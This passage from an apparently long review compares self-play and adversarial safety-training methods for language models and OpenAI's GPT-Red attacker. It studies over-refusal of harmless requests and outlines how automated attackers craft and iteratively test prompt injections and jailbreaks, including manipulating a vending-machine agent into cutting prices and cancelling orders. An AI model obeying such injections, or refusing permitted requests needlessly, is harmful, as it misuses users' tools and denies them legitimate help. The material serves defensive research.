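| Self-play with hidden reasoning | 14.0% | 85.2% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with hidden reasoning and supervised data | 21.4% | 93.6% | 94.9% |

Without hidden reasoning, the model answered only 52.8% of the lookalikes, compared with 93.6% for the full method. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to hidden reasoning, which they say leads to more nuanced decisions, but the full method also uses supervised data. The third row is a fairer comparison because it also leaves out supervised data, and it shows that hidden reasoning accounts for 32 of the 41 points.

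Each step that restored compliance with lookalikes also let through more harmful answers, so part of the change is reduced caution. Hidden reasoning also made this model better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, raising its score on the measure above from 50 to 71. It did not consistently help the other models. The score rose by about 4 points on the two larger Qwen models, but fell from 58 to 44 on the smallest and from 41 to 38 on the Llama model with refusals removed.

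XSTest can be misleading on its own. In the same table, the version that refused nearly half the lookalikes had the best XSTest score of the four, so a developer who checked only XSTest would have concluded that it rarely over-refused.

### Three teams, three answers

La Malfa and colleagues, in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, also tested Self-RedTeam's Qwen models on harmless requests and found the opposite. Paulus and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version with GPT-4o as judge. Each cell gives the share of requests answered before and after self-play.

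| Test and model | Liu and colleagues | La Malfa and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, 3B | 87.2% → 89.0% | 96.0% → 93.2% | – |
| XSTest, 7B | 94.8% → 96.0% | 91.2% → 88.8% | 82.4% → 82.8% |
| XSTest, 14B | 95.6% → 96.3% | 98.4% → 96.8% | – |
| Lookalikes, 3B | 99.2% → 96.6% | 99.2% → 100% | – |
| Lookalikes, 7B | 99.2% → 97.9% | 99.2% → 99.2% | 100% → 98.4% |
| Lookalikes, 14B | 99.2% → 96.9% | 100% → 99.6% | – |

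Liu and colleagues found a rise on XSTest and a fall on the lookalikes. La Malfa and colleagues found a fall on XSTest and almost no change on the lookalikes.

The XSTest changes are small, amounting to between about one and seven of the test's 250 harmless questions per model. No single change is clearly beyond chance, although the two teams that tested all three model sizes each found a consistent direction across sizes.

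The three teams started with the same public 7-billion-parameter model, but their XSTest scores for it before self-play training range from 82.4% to 94.8%. That 12-point spread is several times larger than any effect of self-play in the table. The questions are unlikely to be the cause, since all three teams used versions of the same testing software from the Allen Institute for AI. The spread probably comes from differences in how each team ran the model and judged its answers. Paulus and colleagues replaced the standard judge with GPT-4o, which may explain their low scores.

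The other two teams must also have used different methods, because their results for the untrained models differ on harmful requests too. Liu and colleagues report that the original 7-billion-parameter model refused 92.0% of StrongREJECT's forbidden prompts, while La Malfa and colleagues report only 47.0%. One possible cause is the instruction given to the model. La Malfa and colleagues say they used the testing software's own prompts. If those prompts omitted the instruction to reason before answering, the team would have tested Self-RedTeam's models in a different format from the one used in training.

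The choice of checkpoint is a less likely explanation. La Malfa and colleagues do not say which Self-RedTeam checkpoints they tested, and they may have tested versions trained without supervised data. But in Liu and colleagues' own tests, those versions also scored higher on XSTest than the original Qwen models.

La Malfa and colleagues blame the lower XSTest scores on conflict between the two roles' updates and call Self-RedTeam "a blunt instrument". Their own method, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), keeps the roles in separate adapters, so it should avoid the problem. However, their paper gives two different scores for two of the three ABS models:

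| Model | Original | Self-RedTeam | ABS, main results | ABS, breakdown by type of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 96.0% | 93.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| 7B | 91.2% | 88.8% | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| 14B | 98.4% | 96.8% | 96.8% | 98.0% |

The 91.5% for the 7B model is probably an error. It equals that model's score for refusing harmful XSTest prompts, and the detailed results in the appendix support 88.4%. The two 14B scores come from different points in training, 98.0% after 100 steps and 96.8% after 125. The main results use the later checkpoint, so they give the fairer comparison. In those results, ABS beat Self-RedTeam at 3B, tied at 14B and was one question behind at 7B. This is too little evidence to show that separating the roles prevents needless refusals.

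### AdvGame's trade-off

Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame's defenders alongside Self-RedTeam's. The last column gives the score on Arena-Hard, the test of difficult user requests.

| Defender | ASR, disguised harmful prompts | Lookalikes answered | XSTest answered | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 69.6% | 100% | 82.4% | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 98.4% | 82.8% | 52.2 |
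| Qwen2.5 7B, AdvGame | 8.5% | 94.4% | 81.2% | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 58.6% | 98.8% | 84.4% | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 72.8% | 75.6% | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame | 6.4% | 69.9% | 88.0% | 41.0 |

On Qwen, AdvGame achieved by far the best balance, cutting the ASR by 61 points while losing fewer than 6 points of compliance with lookalikes. On Llama, its defender refused about 30% of the lookalikes, so "slightly decreased" describes AdvGame's compliance only on Qwen. The Llama defender's XSTest score rose at the same time, so XSTest again failed to detect a large increase in needless refusals.

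Self-RedTeam's Llama model also did much worse here than in the tests by Liu and colleagues, where it answered 93.6% of lookalikes and 94.9% of XSTest. The judge may explain some of the gap, but Paulus and colleagues also trained this model themselves with the public code. Its low attack success rate and weak general answers resemble those of Liu and colleagues' version without supervised data, so Paulus and colleagues may have left those data out.

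### The quality of ordinary answers

Benign compliance does not measure the quality of the answers. Self-play alone lowered AlpacaEval win rates, and supervised data helped restore them. In Liu and colleagues' tests of the full method, win rates for the three Qwen models stayed level or rose slightly, but Llama 3.1's still fell from 24.7% to 21.4%, and the rate for its version without refusals fell from 19.7% to 16.3%.

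Even with supervised data, the full method made models worse at following instructions. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. For the models with ordinary safety training, the share of prompts on which they followed every instruction fell by 6 to 9 percentage points after the full method. For the largest Qwen model, it fell from 80.4% to 74.3%. Training on fixed prompts with supervised data caused a similar loss, so the attacker is not the cause. The Qwen models lost less than 2 points after self-play without hidden reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning format is the main cause for those models. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed.

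AdvGame avoided most of this damage without adding a set of model answers. Its Arena-Hard scores rose by 6 points on Qwen and 7 on Llama, though its AlpacaEval rate on Qwen fell from 29.9% to 27.6%. The likely reason is that its judge compares two answers to a harmless prompt, which rewards the defender for writing the better one. When Paulus and colleagues made the judge score answers one at a time, the Qwen model's Arena-Hard score was 56.3 instead of 61.3. When they froze the attacker, it was 61.8. The gain in helpfulness therefore depends on how the judge works, not on whether the attacker learns.

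### Defences without a learning attacker

Other defences also cause needless refusals. The most extreme case in these studies is LLM-LAT, the rival defence mentioned earlier. It uses latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely even when its internal activations are disturbed. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 answered only one of XSTest's 250 harmless questions after this training. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's compliance fell from 94.8% to 55.2%.

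The same Llama model still answered 82.4% of the WildJailbreak lookalikes. It may have reacted much more to alarming words in short questions than to the style of a jailbreak, or the two tests may have scored its answers differently. The damage went beyond one test, since the model's AlpacaEval win rate also fell from 24.7% to 9.7%.

CircuitBreakers had more moderate effects. Liu and colleagues describe its gains as limited, and on Qwen it changed almost nothing. On Llama, it was competitive with Self-RedTeam. It answered 93.6% of XSTest and 89.2% of the lookalikes, compared with 94.8% and 90.8% for Self-RedTeam, and its AlpacaEval win rate was higher, at 25.7% against 22.0%. Its ASR was lower on DAN and HarmBench's ready-made attacks but higher on WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak. Self-play's advantage was that the same settings worked on both model families.

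### WaltzRL: a partner instead of an attacker

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) address needless refusals more directly in *The Alignment Waltz*. Their method, WaltzRL, replaces the attacker with a second model that helps the first improve its answers. They call this a positive-sum game because both models can gain at once.

An exchange runs as follows:

1. The conversation model answers a user's prompt.
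2. The feedback model reasons about the answer and decides whether it is unsafe and whether it is a needless refusal.
3. If neither is true, the answer stands and the exchange ends.
4. Otherwise, the feedback model writes advice, and the conversation model revises its answer. It receives only the advice, not the reasoning or the two labels.
5. The cycle repeats until the feedback model is satisfied or the exchange reaches a set limit.

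The conversation model earns 1 for an answer that is both safe and not a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. Refusing everything therefore earns nothing on harmless prompts. The feedback model's reward is

$$R_f=\alpha\,R_{\text{improve}}\,R_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,R_{\text{label}}+\gamma\,R_{\text{format}}$$

$R_{\text{improve}}$ is the conversation model's reward after the advice minus its reward before. $R_{\text{label}}$ is 1 if both labels match those of a separate judge and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if a program can read the output. The other symbols are weights.

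Suppose the conversation model refuses to explain how to stop a computer process. The feedback model earns α + λ + γ if it labels this refusal correctly and its advice leads to a helpful answer. If the label is right but the revised answer is still a refusal, it earns λ + γ. If it wrongly accepts the refusal, it earns only γ, and the exchange ends. Zhang and colleagues found it crucial to multiply the improvement by the label reward, because otherwise the improvement term dominated and the labels became less accurate during training.

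The improvement term is also meant to penalise advice that makes an answer worse. But the formula never applies this penalty when exchanges end at satisfactory answers. An answer can get worse only if it was already satisfactory, and the feedback model gives advice on a satisfactory answer only after labelling it wrongly. $R_{\text{label}}$ is then 0, which cancels the penalty. The feedback model therefore loses only the label reward, λ, when it gives advice on a satisfactory answer.

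Both models learn in every training step, using the same basic algorithm as Self-RedTeam. The conversation model trains on both first answers and final revisions, so it learns to answer well on the first try and to use advice. Late in training, most first answers are already safe without being needless refusals.

WaltzRL reduced unsafe answers on WildJailbreak from 39.0% to 4.6% and needless refusals on OR-Bench from 45.3% to 9.9%. Most of the self-play defenders became safer but complied with fewer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, whereas WaltzRL improved substantially on both measures. However, its starting model had a lot of room to improve, since it refused nearly half of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. These results also can't be compared directly with Self-RedTeam's, because Liu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal on OR-Bench.

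Three comparisons help explain the result. Adding a separate safety classifier, which replaces any answer it flags with a refusal, made answers safer but increased needless refusals. Letting the two models cooperate without reinforcement learning reduced both unsafe answers and needless refusals, but the feedback model intervened too often. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the feedback model's advice with a standard sentence based on the correct labels. This worked less well than WaltzRL, so the conversation model evidently benefits from an explanation of what is wrong, especially when it has to turn a refusal into an answer.

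The improvement requires more computation after training. Self-play produces a single defender, but WaltzRL's developers deploy both models, and each intervention requires generating advice and a second answer. However, a successful attack has to get past both models. WaltzRL also takes its training prompts from a fixed dataset, so it doesn't search for new jailbreaks or for new harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, both of which a learning attacker could supply.

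## Has the method been used on a deployed model, and did it work?

OpenAI used self-play to help train GPT-5.6 for public release in 2026. Wallace and colleagues first trained an attacker, GPT-Red, against a group of defenders, then trained GPT-5.6 on its attacks. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 resists prompt injection far better than earlier models. There is little evidence that it refuses harmful requests more reliably, and one outside test found almost no improvement over GPT-5.5 even on prompt injection.

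### One iteration of GPT-Red's training

A prompt injection is direct if a user's message tries to override the developer's instructions. It is indirect if the instruction sits in material that the model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. Wallace and colleagues built most of the training environments from tasks that OpenAI already used to teach its models ordinary skills, including browsing, handling email, calling software functions and writing code. Each iteration runs as follows:

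1. The program picks an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one of the defenders.
2. It chooses an insertion point, usually the result of a tool call, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak private data. The attacker typically sees the user's latest message and the text it may change.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the response and revises the draft. It can do this a limited number of times before it submits a final version.
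4. Programs and language-model judges check that the attack is valid. It earns nothing if it changes something that a real outsider could not control.
5. The program inserts the final attack, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

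The trial queries in step 3 are the main difference from Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, whose attackers write prompts without testing them first. In an experiment with an untrained attacker, revising one attack through repeated queries succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts. The task reward in step 6 serves the same purpose as the harmless seed prompts in Self-RedTeam, because a defender that abandons the user's task cannot earn the full reward.

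GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and Wallace and colleagues believe it is the largest published safety training run. They included ordinary tasks in the training to preserve the model's general abilities.

The attacker's opponents were OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. In the general description of the method, the defenders learn alongside the attacker. The account of the final run mentions only "a suite of past defender models", so it is unclear how much those defenders changed. In smaller controlled runs, defenders trained against a learning attacker resisted direct injections better than those trained against a frozen one.

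### From the attacker to GPT-5.6

Once GPT-Red was finished, OpenAI used it to write prompt injections for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of these attacks by how often they worked against a defender. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing.

OpenAI used adversarial training on GPT-5.6, training it on attacks from GPT-Red, a separate model that had already stopped learning. The self-play took place earlier, between GPT-Red and its own defenders, and no model ever played both roles. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and kept GPT-Red internal.

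Over several releases, the process resembles round-based training with one round per model. Weaker predecessors of GPT-Red supplied attacks for earlier models, and OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described automated red-teaming with reinforcement learning for the company's browser agent. The process also shares the drawback of round-based training, because GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself might succeed much more often, as newer attackers did in SEAS.

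### Harmful requests

Some of GPT-Red's training environments covered the problem that most self-play research addresses, in which an attacker tries to get a model to answer harmful requests. The attacker steers a conversation towards disallowed help, in one message or over several turns. For example, it might turn a harmless exchange about fixing software towards writing malware. A judge uses a rubric to score how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or giving a safe answer.

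Wallace and colleagues added two filters to stop the attacker from earning easy rewards. One rejects attacks that already contain the harmful content and only ask for a superficial change, such as a translation. The other rejects attacks that do not look like plausible user conversations. The rubric measures only harm, so any pressure to stay helpful must come from the other training tasks.

GPT-Red was trained less on these jailbreaks than on prompt injection, and Wallace and colleagues report no results for them. They also describe the attacks in GPT-5.6's training as prompt injections. It would therefore be surprising if GPT-Red had made GPT-5.6 much better at refusing harmful requests, and other tests show no sign that it did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol, tested without its additional safeguards, performed about as well as GPT-5.5 against multi-turn jailbreaks.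 OpenAI calls these results directional because it is still revising the test.

OpenAI relies on separate classifiers to block harmful answers that the model would otherwise give. It used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests without redesign. The best one it found at first let an attacker complete 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, but none after further fixes. However, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found other universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. Unlike real attackers, its testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning and live classifier labels. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

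### Results on prompt injection

OpenAI has published several tests of GPT-Red and GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the per-attempt figures that OpenAI added to the system card in August.

| Target | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | New indirect injections by GPT-Red, in scenarios from a public competition | Success in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans |
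| GPT-5.6 Sol | New indirect injections by GPT-Red, in similar scenarios | 3.77% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | New direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-5.6 | Strong attacks, datasets and a whole domain (coding) kept out of training | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| GPT-5.6 | Human attacks from the competition, replayed | The model resisted all of them |

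#### GPT-Red against human attackers

The scenarios in the first row come from a competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Each participant controlled one piece of text that an agent would read. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a harmful action without revealing in its final reply that anything was wrong.

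Wallace and colleagues recreated these scenarios, removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red (2026), humans succeeded in 13% of scenarios. This figure is probably an average over individual human attacks, because the paper on GPT-Red reports an average attack success rate. It is unlikely to be the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded, because Dziemian and colleagues found that even the most resistant model in the competition, Claude Opus 4.5, failed in 35% of scenarios. If it is an average, the comparison understates what a large group of people can find when they keep trying.

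Training accounts for only part of GPT-Red's lead over the humans. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test attacks on the target first, though GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

GPT-5.1 was also easy to attack by mid-2026. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attack success rates for models such as GPT-5.1 reached 92% on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan.

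GPT-Red has also attacked a working product, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation of the agent before sending its attack to the real one. GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. This is good evidence that GPT-Red can find weaknesses in systems it did not train on, though it does not show how well GPT-5.6 resists such attacks.

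#### GPT-5.6 as the target

The 84% for GPT-5.1 is the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once, while the 3.77% for Sol is the share of all attempts that succeeded. An attacker that succeeded once in every 20 attempts in every scenario would score 100% on the first measure and 5% on the second, so the two figures do not mean that vulnerability fell from 84% to about 4%. Wallace and colleagues do compare models by the share of successful attempts, and on that measure each model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 did better than the one before.

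Even if each attack rarely succeeds, an attacker who keeps trying can still have a good chance of success. In the Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack broke Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time, but the rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. However, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 without the additional safeguards that protect its products, so attacks on those products might succeed less often.

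The 0.05% attack success rate for direct injections means one success in 2,000 attempts, but it depends on which attacks the test includes. A separate test used only attacks that imitate the defender's own reasoning, a type that an earlier attacker had specialised in. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.6's remaining 4.1% failure rate is still about 80 times the rate for direct injections overall, though the two tests used different tasks and grading, which may explain part of the difference.

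The test sets kept out of training are the hardest in the table. On the set where the model did worst, nearly half the attacks succeeded. Wallace and colleagues deliberately kept the strongest attacks for testing, and they note that labeling and grading errors sometimes make a perfect score impossible. The perfect score on the human attacks is less informative, because people wrote those attacks against older models and could not adjust them to GPT-5.6.

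### How much did GPT-Red contribute?

OpenAI has not published results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 also differ in general ability and in the rest of their training, so we cannot attribute the whole gap between them to self-play.

The system card has a table showing what share of attacks each model resisted when tested on a fixed collection of known injections. One part covers connectors, which link a model to services such as email, and the other covers web search and function calls.

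| Attacks through | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Search and function calls | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | – | 91.0% |

Almost all the improvement on connectors came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Self-play may have contributed, but OpenAI's accounts disagree on when it began using GPT-Red's predecessors. Wallace and colleagues write that these predecessors supplied attacks from GPT-5.2 onwards, while OpenAI's announcement gives GPT-5.3 as the first model. If the announcement is right, the improvement between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 came from other training.

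The later rise on search and function calls fits better with a contribution from GPT-Red. But GPT-5.5 has no score, so we can't tell how much of the rise came with the final version of the attacker.

### OpenAI's claim about over-refusal

In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that it ran targeted tests for over-refusal and that normal capabilities were unaffected. It concludes that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests. The announcement gives no over-refusal scores, and the paper mentions such a test but gives no result for it, even in its appendices. Without these results, nobody outside OpenAI can check the claim, though it may well be true.

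A model that is over-cautious about prompt injection might refuse harmless questions and also ignore instructions it should follow, such as the steps in an emailed checklist that a user has asked it to carry out. XSTest and similar tests would not reveal the second problem. Rewarding the defender for completing its task should help, but only if some training tasks require it to follow instructions in the material it reads.

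The closest published figures are for biology. OpenAI reports that the share of harmless advanced-biology requests that the model did not refuse rose from 91.7% for GPT-5.5 to 98.9% for Sol, while the share of safe responses to the most dangerous requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. The model apparently became somewhat less cautious in this area. OpenAI had also added training data on the boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer, so these figures are weak evidence of GPT-Red's effect.

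### A test from outside OpenAI

The most relevant independent result comes from a competitor. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures from Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Opus 5. The benchmark measures how often an attacker succeeds with an indirect injection within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
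| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the benchmark with Gray Swan, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they work widely.

In Anthropic's tests, Sol was barely more resistant than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI's own tests show a clear improvement. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, and it may have run OpenAI's models with different settings. The results may also differ because GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so it may resist them better than attacks from other sources. If so, training against one attacker would have the same weakness as using a fixed set of attacks.

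The benchmark may miss two other benefits. GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, so the comparison measures only the latest step of the programme. The benchmark also covers only indirect injections, whereas OpenAI reports its lowest failure rate on direct ones.

### Other laboratories

Other laboratories use automated attackers, but most published accounts concern testing. VentureBeat lists Shade, a tool from Gray Swan, among the injection tests that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.8. Dziemian and colleagues describe Shade as a learned attacker that companies have used to evaluate frontier models. For training, Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic as an example of the more common method, which rewards a model for resisting attacks from human testers, other language models or real incidents. This method does not need an attacker that learns alongside the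 defender.

AI labs do not publish all their training methods, so Anthropic may use something closer to self-play than it has described. If it does not, Claude's lead on the benchmark shows that a model can become highly resistant to indirect injection without self-play.

Whichever training method is used, the failures that remain still matter when a model can take actions. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, discussed a challenge in which about 6,000 attempts failed to extract a secret from an agent running Claude Opus 4.6. He thinks AI labs' training has made such attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.
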